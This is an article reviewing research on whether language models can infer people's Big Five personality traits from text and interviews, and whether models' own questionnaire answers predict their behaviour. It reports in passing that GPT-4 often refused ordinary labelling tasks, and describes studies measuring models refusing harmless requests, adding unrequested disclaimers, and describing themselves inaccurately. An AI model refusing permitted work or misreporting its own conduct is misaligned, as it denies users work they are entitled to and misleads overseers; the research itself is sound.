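Labels are also unstable for people near the cutoff. With a reliability of .90, about 14% of people would get the opposite label if they took an equivalent questionnaire. With a reliability of .75, about 23% would.

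### What models achieved on the labels

Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, tested six models on the essays. The models' average accuracy over the five traits ranged from 52% to 57%, which corresponds to correlations of about .06 to .22 if the models labelled half the students high on each trait. Earlier studies with GPT-3.5 had reached 57% to 60%.

The answers were more lopsided than the averages suggest. On neuroticism, GPT-4o gave the right label to 94% of the students in the high group but only 12% of those in the low group. It labelled almost everyone as high in neuroticism, perhaps because people who write down whatever comes to mind often write about their worries.

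The researchers also had each model mark the passages relevant to a trait, then removed them and asked for the label again. On openness, GPT-4o correctly labelled 20% of the low group and 89% of the high group before the removal, and 75% and 46% after it. Its overall accuracy rose only from 55% to 60%. Removing the passages therefore mainly moved the line the model drew between low and high. Accuracy depends on both where a model draws that line and how well it ranks people, so a single figure can't separate the two.

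*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues) tests such labels more broadly. The researchers gave GPT-4 and four small open models the essays, the Facebook posts of about 250 myPersonality users, and 14,221 Reddit posts from PANDORA. They used a short prompt and a longer one that described each trait in detail.

No combination of model and prompt gave consistently reliable labels. Openness and agreeableness were easier to detect than extraversion and neuroticism. The longer prompt produced fewer unusable answers but made the models more likely to label a trait as present. GPT-4 often refused to answer. The researchers put the accuracy of older, specially trained programs at around 60%, and only one open model came close, with the longer prompt.

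They recommend reporting how many people in each group a model identifies correctly, because accuracy can be misleading when the groups are unequal. They set a high cutoff for the Reddit posts to keep only clear cases of each trait, so 18% of posts counted as highly conscientious. A program that always answered "low" would have been right 82% of the time. Popa and colleagues' Facebook results have the same problem, since 71% of users in their sample were high in openness. Always answering "high" would have beaten all 11 combinations of model and prompt, the best of which was right 67% of the time.

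The short prompt also included the instruction "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person," but the labels describe the person. If a calm student wrote a worried essay, a model that correctly called the essay worried would be marked wrong.

More recent models haven't done much better. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) had GPT-5.4 mini label all 2,468 essays. The correlations between its labels and the students' ranged from .12 (neuroticism) to .22 (conscientiousness). If the model had labelled half the students high, these figures would correspond to about .18 and .34 for full scores, close to GPT-4's results on Facebook posts. The essays have been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

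The researchers also tested five models on 226 introductions that graduate students had posted in a course forum. The students had completed the BFI-44, and the researchers used the midpoint of the scale as the cutoff. Most students were on the same side of the midpoint for openness and agreeableness, so those labels were of little use. Only extraversion gave a fairly consistent signal, with a correlation of .23 for GPT-4o mini. The correlation fell to .06 when the researchers masked most words about topics and personal details, probably because sociable students mention their social activities.

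The models almost always failed on single Facebook updates. Only 4 of 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. An update contained about 17 words, which was too little text for any questionnaire to make a difference.

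## Interviews compared with 44-item and 50-item questionnaires

Interviewers can ask questions that reveal personality, while Facebook posts and LinkedIn profiles may contain little evidence of it. In two 2026 analyses, researchers interviewed people to assess their personality and compared a model's estimates with scores on the BFI-44 or the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, which have eight to ten items per trait. The average correlations were .46 and .56, compared with .10 for GPT-4.1 Mini in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.

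### Twenty short chats and the IPIP-50

In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Each trait had four opening questions. One for extraversion was whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, and one for agreeableness was about the last time someone had asked them for help. The model asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A second model then read each person's 20 transcripts and scored the five traits. The participants also filled in the IPIP-50.

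| Trait | Correlation with the IPIP-50 | 95% confidence interval for 33 people |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .58 | .30 to .77 |
| Openness | .46 | .14 to .69 |
| Neuroticism | .44 | .11 to .68 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .09 to .67 |
| Agreeableness | .38 | .04 to .64 |

The researchers had hoped for 100 participants but had 33, so the order of the traits is very uncertain. But all five correlations are well above those in the interview benchmark for the same traits, so the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

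Matšenas and colleagues also describe the chat and questionnaire scores as statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, because paired t-tests found no significant difference between the averages. This is weak evidence, since a t-test on 33 people would miss a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations about four times in ten. The researchers concede this for conscientiousness. Equal averages also don't show whether the model gave high scores to the right people.

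Participants rated the accuracy of the chat-based scores at about 4 out of 5 on average, the same as they rated the questionnaire scores. So people find such a profile acceptable, but they often accept quite generic descriptions of themselves as accurate.

The study's design probably helped the model. Someone who says they would rather be alone after a hard day has nearly answered an extraversion item. All participants also chatted before completing the questionnaire, so the conversations may have influenced their ratings. The same applies to the study in which Peters, Cerf and Matz told a chatbot to assess its users, where the chatbot's estimates had a similar average correlation (.44) with the 60-item BFI-2.

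### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger study. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, following a script by sociologists that covered life story, family, work, health, money and politics. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then answered the BFI-44 and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

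The researchers put a person's whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They used GPT-4o in 2024, then repeated the work in 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and retitled the paper.

Their main figure for the Big Five is the correlation across each person's own five trait scores, which was .78 in 2024 and .83 with the newer model. The correlation across people is the relevant figure for a comparison with the BFI-10 benchmark. The supplement to the 2026 version reports it for Claude Opus 5.5, with an average of .56 over the five traits. This result, from more than a thousand participants, is the most solid evidence so far that a model can rank strangers on the Big Five from an interview.

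The table shows the mean absolute error on the BFI-44, in points on the 1-to-5 scale. For the first column of figures, the model received only the person's age, sex, race, party and ideology.

| Trait | Demographics only, Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview, GPT-4o | Interview, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
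| Neuroticism | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Openness | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Claude Opus 5.5, given five facts about a person, did slightly better than GPT-4o, given a two-hour interview. The newer model seems to estimate more accurately where most people score, which is enough for a low error.

The interviews helped most with neuroticism. Claude Opus 5.5 also read the transcripts of 200 participants and judged, for each of the 44 items, whether the person had said or implied how they would rate themselves. It found that they had for 84% of the neuroticism items but only 29% of the openness items. The interview script asks people how they have been feeling and whether they struggle with depression or anxiety, but it has no questions about art or imagination.

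A model given a person's answers to the General Social Survey and to questions about the other four traits, but no interview, had an average error of 0.49 points, compared with 0.57 for a model given the interview. Park, Zou and colleagues split the error into parts and found that the two models were about equally good at judging which of a person's traits were high and which were low (correlations of .82 and .83). The interview-based model was worse at estimating the average of the person's five scores and how far apart they were. One likely reason is that a person's other ratings show how they use a rating scale, for example whether they avoid the extremes. An interview reveals little about these habits, which affect every self-report score, however long the questionnaire.

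### Dividing by people's own consistency

The best-known result of the 2024 paper is that the simulated people answered the General Social Survey "85% as accurately" as the participants did themselves. The figure is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the model matches / share that the person repeats two weeks later

Suppose someone answers 20 questions and gives the same answer to 16 of them (80%) two weeks later. If the model matches 14 of the 20 original answers (70%), its normalised accuracy is .70/.80, or .875. In the study, the model matched 68.85% of people's answers and people repeated 81.25% of their own, which gives .85.

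Adjusting for participants' own consistency is sensible because a model shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict answers that people change within two weeks. But the resulting ratio is easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that 85% isn't the rate of agreement. Matšenas and colleagues write that the simulations reached a correlation of .95 on the Big Five, but .95 is the correlation between the participants' own two sets of scores, and the simulations reached .78.

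Random guessing would match about 27% of the answers, for a normalised accuracy of .33 rather than zero, and a model given only a few demographic facts reached .71. The interviews therefore closed about half of the distance between .71 and a perfect score of 1, which is a less impressive result than the 85% figure suggests.

A model can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own, although the method assumes that the person's own consistency is the most a model could achieve. If someone would answer "agree" to a question 80% of the time and "disagree" 20% of the time, two of their answers match with a probability of .8² + .2², or 68%. A model that always answers "agree" matches 80% of their answers, so its normalised accuracy is 1.18.

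Correlations have the same problem, because their ceiling is the square root of the retest reliability, not the reliability. Participants' BFI-44 trait scores had a retest correlation of .86 across people. Dividing the model's correlation of .56 by .86 gives .65, while dividing it by the square root of .86 gives .60. The 2026 supplement uses the square root for this figure and also allows for the small amount of noise in the model's answers, which gives .61.

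For the within-person correlations, the researchers divided the model's correlation for each person by that person's own retest correlation and then averaged the ratios, which can produce odd results. Someone whose five trait scores are nearly equal can have a low retest correlation because tiny changes reorder the scores. If the model reaches .80 for two people whose retest correlations are .95 and .40, the ratios are .84 and 2.00 and their average is 1.42, although the model did equally well for both. In the 2024 paper, the normalised correlations for the Big Five had a mean of .80 and a standard deviation of 1.88, so some individual ratios must have been extreme.

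The 2026 figures show how misleading a normalised correlation can be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.00 when it had both the interview and the other questionnaire answers, which suggests that it predicted people's trait profiles as well as they could themselves. However, its raw correlation was .86, compared with .95 for the participants. Its average error was 0.47 points, while the participants' second scores differed from their first by 0.30.

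The two-week gap also affects the results, because people may remember their answers, which makes them look more consistent and the model look worse. Park, Zou and colleagues compared their participants with people who had answered the same survey questions two years apart. For 108 of 131 questions, the two-week consistency was higher than the reliability estimated from the longer gaps. With a longer gap, the simulations would have had a higher normalised accuracy even if their predictions were the same.

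### Traits but not decisions

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu tested whether an interview also reveals what people would decide. They recruited 20 adults in October 2025 and 26 more in September 2026. Each participant typed answers to ten questions from a DeepSeek model on topics such as fears, coping with stress and relationships. The model then asked three to five follow-up questions. Afterwards, participants filled in the BFI-44, reported their Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 personality types) and responded to 25 dilemmas, such as how to treat a friend who keeps cancelling plans.

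GPT-5 read the transcripts and predicted all of these responses. The researchers divided the Big Five scores into high and low, and the table shows how often the model chose the right half. The percentages combine the two groups of participants.

| Trait | Ten core questions | With follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 76% | 85% |
| Conscientiousness | 63% | 70% |
| Agreeableness | 50% | 59% |
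| Extraversion | 54% | 52% |
| Neuroticism | 59% | 43% |
| Average | 60% | 62% |

With 46 people, the standard error of each percentage is about 7 points, so only openness and conscientiousness are clearly above the 50% expected by chance. The results also differed sharply between the two groups. GPT-5 was right about extraversion for 30% of the first group and 69% of the second.

The cut-off makes these percentages harder to interpret. The researchers describe the trait scores as running from 1 to 40 and split them at 21. But the BFI-44 scales have different numbers of items, and if the scores are simple sums, openness runs from 10 to 50. A score of 21 would then mean an average answer of 2.1 out of 5, so nearly everyone would count as high, and the model could classify most people correctly on openness by labelling everyone high.

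Information about the person made almost no difference on the dilemmas. GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%. The 26 people in the second group also answered four fixed follow-up questions, which worked about as well as the tailored ones (39.4% and 40.2%).

To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 examine GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice. Because an auditor who knows the answer can find evidence with hindsight, they also had it read the transcripts without seeing any answers. It found relevant material for 52% of the person-dilemma pairs, but the option this material favoured was the person's choice in only 35% of those cases, whereas the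 most common answer was right in 48%. People had described their values and habits in general terms, which rarely settled a particular dilemma.

Su, Liu and Hu conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies", but the evidence about decisions is stronger than the evidence about traits. The follow-up questions raised the share of people whose Myers-Briggs type was among the model's two guesses from 33% to 54%, but the average match on the BFI-44 rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. The researchers treat the Myers-Briggs result only as supporting evidence because the self-reported types are coarse.

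The dilemma answers are also an uncertain ground truth, because nobody answered the dilemmas twice. Ten of the questions formed five pairs that posed the same trade-off in different ways, and participants took the same side on both questions in a pair only 33% of the time. If the answers are that unstable, even a model that had very good information about a person would often predict their answers incorrectly.

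Park, Zou and colleagues found something similar in games about sharing and trust played for real money, and they did test people twice. The interview-based model's predictions correlated only .11 with the participants' choices, averaged over the five games. The participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated .44, so their choices were stable enough to be partly predictable.

### Brief written answers

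Language models may not need an interview to assess personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and similar models on two samples, one of which had recorded spontaneous streams of thought, without training the models on participants' scores. The researchers encourage psychologists to use such models more widely. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the models predicted personality, behaviour and daily emotions at least as accurately as the people closest to the participants did. Models that accurate would do far better than those in the BFI-10 benchmark.

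*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* is less encouraging about untrained models. In a large sample of answers to open-ended personality questions, agreement with self-reports rose as the researchers used more sophisticated models and customised them more for the task, and models with no training on the task did worst. Both findings can be true, because an untrained model can do as well as a friend and still do worse than a trained one. They also fit the October 2026 article on the interview benchmark, in which a fine-tuned model did far better than an untrained one, though the fine-tuned model may only have recognised which group a person belonged to.

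### The gap between these results and the BFI-10 benchmark

The longer questionnaires probably explain about a quarter of the gap. In Rammstedt and John's data, the correlation with ratings by friends and partners was about a fifth lower for the BFI-10 than for the BFI-44. If the models' correlations fell by the same proportion, Park, Zou and colleagues' correlation of .56 would be .44 with the BFI-10, and Matšenas and colleagues' .46 would be about .36, both still far above .10.

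The questions probably matter more. The benchmark's interviews were about particular days and events, so the model had to infer from a few episodes what the person is usually like. Matšenas and colleagues asked about preferences and typical situations, and the two-hour interviews covered people's whole lives. All three sets of interviews dealt with stress or mistakes, for example, but GPT-4.1 Mini's correlation for neuroticism in the benchmark was only .07. A calm person can also describe a frightening event, so that description is weaker evidence of neuroticism than a statement that one has struggled with anxiety for years, which is close to a self-rating.

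The amount of text seems less important. In 2024, Park, Zou and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript. This left about 1,300 words per person, less than half as many as in the benchmark. Normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from .85 to .79, and the pattern was similar for the Big Five.

Stronger models do better on the same text. Given the same interviews, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.67 points on the BFI-44 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.57. The benchmark used small and mid-sized models, so a better one would probably have raised its correlations. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a small model, and it reached a correlation of .46 when the questions suited the task. Any scoring errors in the benchmark's questionnaire data would widen the gap further, and a better model wouldn't fix them.

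Researchers could test how far shortening the questionnaire alone lowers the .56. All ten BFI-10 items are in the BFI-44, and Park, Zou and colleagues let academic researchers apply for access to the participants' answers and the models' predictions, so the same 1,052 people could be scored on just those ten items.

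## Questionnaires answered by the models themselves

In the studies described so far, a person filled in the questionnaire and a model tried to match the result. Researchers also give questionnaires to the models, which answer either in the role of a particular person or as themselves. The scales in these studies are often long, and the models' answers tend to be at least as consistent as people's, so measurement error explains little when the results are poor.

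### Predicting nine questionnaires from twenty answers

*From Five Dimensions to Many* used data from 816 Chinese adults who had answered 20 Big Five items and nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The researchers gave a model one person's 20 answers, told it to play that person, and had it answer every item of the other nine questionnaires. They did this for all 816 people, with models including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

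They then calculated how strongly the Big Five traits correlated with the other scales in people's real answers and in the generated ones. A straight line relating the two sets of correlations accounted for more than 88% of the variation (R² > .88). A simpler program that only compared the wording of the items reached an R² of .52. However, the generated correlations were too strong, with Gemini's about 1.42 times the real ones.

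A close match of this kind shows that the models know how traits go together in general. It says little about whether they know any particular person. Suppose neuroticism correlates .40 with anxiety in real people. The model sees a person's neuroticism answers but nothing else that bears on their anxiety, so whatever else varies in its anxiety scores is guesswork. The correlation between generated and real anxiety is then

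r(generated, real anxiety) = r(neuroticism, generated anxiety) × r(neuroticism, real anxiety)

A model that reproduced the human correlation of .40 exactly would do perfectly on the comparison of correlations, but its anxiety scores would correlate only .16 (.40 × .40) with people's real scores. A model that exaggerated the correlation by a factor of 1.42 would reach .23. The highest possible correlation with the real scores is .40, which a model can reach only by making anxiety depend entirely on neuroticism, a gross exaggeration of how the two are related in people.

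The formula also explains why the models that exaggerated the correlations most were the best at predicting individuals (R² = .95). A model that adds less guesswork to its answers will have both stronger correlations and better predictions. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' conclusion that exaggeration is a "core functional mechanism".

For the five models with published figures, individuals' generated scores correlated .37 to .44 with their real ones, averaged over the scales. These correlations account for 14% to 20% of the variation between people. The human scales had an average alpha of .75, so correcting for their unreliability would raise the correlations only to between .43 and .51. Most of the remaining error probably comes from missing information, because twenty answers about personality don't determine how stressed someone is during a pandemic, when these people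 took part.

For this reason, the researchers consider correlations with individual scores an unfair test, and they say it explains why their results look so much better than those of Zhu and colleagues' interview benchmark. This is a reasonable defence of the models, which came close to matching algorithms trained on the same data. But it weakens the paper's conclusion that models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits".

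The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. The researchers had other models identify which of the 20 answers each prediction relied on, and compared the result with the weights in a regression trained on data from real people. The two agreed almost perfectly on traits (r = .98) but only weakly on single items (r = .21). So the models correctly relied on neuroticism to predict anxiety, but were poor at identifying which neuroticism questions mattered most. Their reasoning often reduced a person to a short description, such as sensitive, imaginative and prone to worry. When the researchers supplied only that description, without the 20 answers, the average correlation with real scores fell only slightly (from .44 to .40 for Claude).

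### Answers that are too consistent

The generated answers had an average alpha of .87, compared with .75 for the people. *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that when GPT-4 played real individuals with known Big Five profiles, its answers were more internally consistent than theirs.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* describes the models as idealised participants who filter out the noise in human answers, which would explain why correcting for unreliability removes nearly all the exaggeration. Careless answering accounts for only a small part of that noise. Among the 309 people who took their time over every questionnaire, the correlations were 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample, far short of 1.42.

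Some of the variation counted as noise in alpha is a stable part of the person, such as worrying constantly about money and never about health. A model that answers every item from the same short description will portray this person as moderately worried about both, which raises alpha by leaving out what is particular to them.

If generated data overstates a scale's reliability, developers who first test short questionnaires on simulated people may cut too many items. Suppose a ten-item scale has an alpha of .75 among real people and .87 in generated data, and its developer wants the shortest version with a reliability of at least .70. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four items would be enough in the generated data, but eight would be needed among real people, for whom the four-item version would have a reliability of only .55. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi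 and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT's answers to a brief Big Five questionnaire with those of 111 Italian students and answered the question in their title with "maybe not yet".

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that answers new questions as a specific person, using a lot of information about them, usually their answers to earlier surveys. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested twins built on several models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4.

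On 17 tasks about judgement and decision-making, the twins' accuracy was between 68% and 72%, depending on the model. For single items, most correlations across people were below .30, and on about half the tasks these correlations were no better than a random baseline. As in Park, Zou and colleagues' simulations, correlations within each person's set of answers were much higher.

The twins also made too few human mistakes. Zhang and Ma checked 16 well-known effects found in the human sample, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which normally pulls their estimates towards it. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

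On the Big Five, twins given only demographic facts about a person did poorly, while twins given the person's earlier answers on closely related topics did almost as well as twins given all the information. Models in the interview studies also did best when people had more or less rated themselves already.

Zhang and Ma then tested whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in twins as in people. They first checked whether the items form the same groups in both, and the twins often passed, at least partly. Gemma 4 recovered the five traits whatever information it had. They then checked whether each item reflects its trait equally strongly in both, a property called metric invariance, and no model passed. In one of the two datasets, more than half the items differed significantly, often because they were more closely tied to the trait in the twins' answers. A trait score therefore doesn't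 have quite the same meaning for a twin as for the person it imitates.

The researchers also tried to correct the twins' answers afterwards by forcing them into the same distribution as people's. This made the correlations on single items worse, as one might expect, since a realistic spread of answers doesn't help if the wrong twins get the high scores.

### Changing the order of the options

When a model answers as itself, there is no person to compare it with, so researchers first asked whether the scores were at least stable. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, all long since superseded. They used three formats from earlier studies, which lettered the options, numbered them, or had the model reply with a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree).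 They also ran each format with the options or the scale reversed. The table shows some of ChatGPT's scores.

| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Number only | Number only, scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 3.55 |
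| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 | 3.60 |

ChatGPT scored as very extraverted in one format and slightly introverted in another. The scores vary far more between formats than between traits, so they mostly measure the format. The questionnaire had 60 items per trait, so having too few items is unlikely to explain this variation.

The last two columns are close to mirror images around 3. ChatGPT may have picked much the same number whichever end of the scale meant "agree", though the same pattern would appear if the researchers hadn't converted the scores after reversing the scale. A missed conversion can't explain all the results, because the smallest Llama 2 model went from 2.37 to 4.70 on extraversion, and a missed conversion alone would have given 3.63.

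In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the answer options in the Big Five Inventory and got a weighted kappa of only .40 between a model's two sets of answers. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's scores didn't depend on the order of the options.

Models answer consistently when the questionnaire's format stays fixed. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) reports 20 runs of the BFI for each of three OpenAI models. GPT-5's trait scores had standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.37 points across the runs. Its profile was also very flattering, with averages of 4.69 for conscientiousness (people average 3.55) and 2.11 for neuroticism (people average 3.04). A score can be highly repeatable and still depend on how the researcher laid out the options, which retesting in the same format would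 not reveal.

### Three questionnaires and 500 chatbots

A short questionnaire could in principle make these problems worse. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 500 chatbots built on GPT-4o each fill in three questionnaires of different lengths, the BFI-2-XS, the full BFI-2 and a 120-item questionnaire. They had told each chatbot that it was, for example, extremely kind and extremely honest, and had given it one of five jobs, such as planning a trip or comforting someone. Each chatbot then had one user, who rated its personality on the BFI-2-XS.

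| Questionnaire the chatbot answered | Items per trait | Average correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BFI-2-XS | 3 | .31 |
| BFI-2 | 12 | .31 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 24 | .32 |

Questionnaire length made no difference. In people, whose answers to items on the same trait correlate around .30, going from 3 items to 24 should raise a correlation from .31 to about .40. The chatbots' answers contain much less random error because they all follow from the same few adjectives in the prompt, which three questions are enough to recover. Scores on the three questionnaires also correlated with each other, at .85 to .88 on average.

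Brevity may also have affected the users' ratings, which came from a three-item scale and a single short session. Correcting for their reliability of about .56 would raise the correlation from .31 to about .42. That correction applies equally to all three questionnaires.

The correlations behind this average also vary widely. The correlation with users' ratings was about .58 for agreeableness and between .17 and .36 for the other four traits. For extraversion, it was .40 when the chatbot helped with problems in public service, but .03 when it gave emotional support. A chatbot instructed to be withdrawn still has to respond warmly to someone whose parents are angry about a failed exam. Its questionnaire answers reflect its instructions, while users see behavior that also depends on the task.

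### Reliable answers that don't predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models filled in the BFI-44 and did four tasks. In one, they chose how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, read someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again, which showed how easily they gave in. The other two tasks measured their implicit bias and how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

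When the models answered in the role of various characters, the BFI-44 had average alphas from .79 for agreeableness to .86 for extraversion, almost the same as for American students. But in the first three tasks, even the traits that should have been the best predictors of behaviour correlated with it at only .06 to .07. Of 88 correlations, each between one trait and one task in one model, three were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

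Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that measurement noise doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the high alphas and the low correlations come from different conditions. In the test of behaviour, the models didn't play characters. The researchers varied only technical settings, such as the randomness of the output and the wording of the general instructions, and the average alphas ranged from .24 to .72. The conclusion still holds, because even at an alpha of .24, correcting a correlation of .07 for measurement noise raises it only to .14.

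A more serious limitation of the design is that each correlation compares runs of the same model, so it measures whether a model gives in more often on the runs where it rates itself as more agreeable. A model's character probably changes little when only the random seed changes, which would leave little for a correlation to detect. Research the paper cites also found that broad traits only weakly predict single behaviours in people, with correlations rarely above .20, so .07 is a smaller failure than it seems.

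The researchers also wrote questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. For the first three tasks, the answers correlated .40 on average with what the model then did, about as well as people's stated intentions predict their actions. But the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and each set of questions described a particular policy, such as avoiding losses, which the models then tended to adopt.

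When the task was moved to a new conversation, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from .47 to −.07 for giving in to others, so the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. For confidence, the correlation fell only from .67 to .53. Just two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation over all the tasks. Playing a character made the models' self-reports more stable between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those reports.

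### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires ask about parties and artistic interests, which have little to do with how a chatbot behaves. Juan Manuel Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about model behaviors such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 25 models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. After a factor analysis, 100 items remained in five scales of 10 to 29 items, with alphas of at least .93.

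To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three other models judged all of them, and human raters judged 300. Unlike Kocielnik and colleagues' test, this one compares models with each other, so there are real differences to detect.

| Scale | Correlation with human ratings | Corrected for unreliability in both |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 |
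| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 |

The average was .09 (confidence interval −.07 to .18). Guardedness is the most informative case, because the human ratings were most reliable there and agreed best with the ratings by other models (r = .63). Observers could see which models were guarded, but the models' own answers didn't reflect it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

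The correlation for verbosity, the exception, is uncertain. With 25 models, its interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was also nearly unrelated to how many words a model wrote (r = .12).

The scales for models have almost no noise but barely correlate with what observers see, which is the reverse of the BFI-10's problem. People's two-item scores are noisy but still agree moderately with the ratings of friends and partners, because people know something about themselves. Adding items to the models' scales can't help, since their reliability is already close to its maximum and the problem is low validity.

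One possible reason is that developers train models to describe themselves as good assistants, and that training need not change what the models do. The questionnaire format may also contribute. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of agree-or-disagree statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their questionnaire ranking (r = −.07).

The choice of ground truth can affect how accurate the models' self-reports appear. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by other models but only .18 with human ratings. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = .04) in a single test. An evaluator who used only other models as judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.
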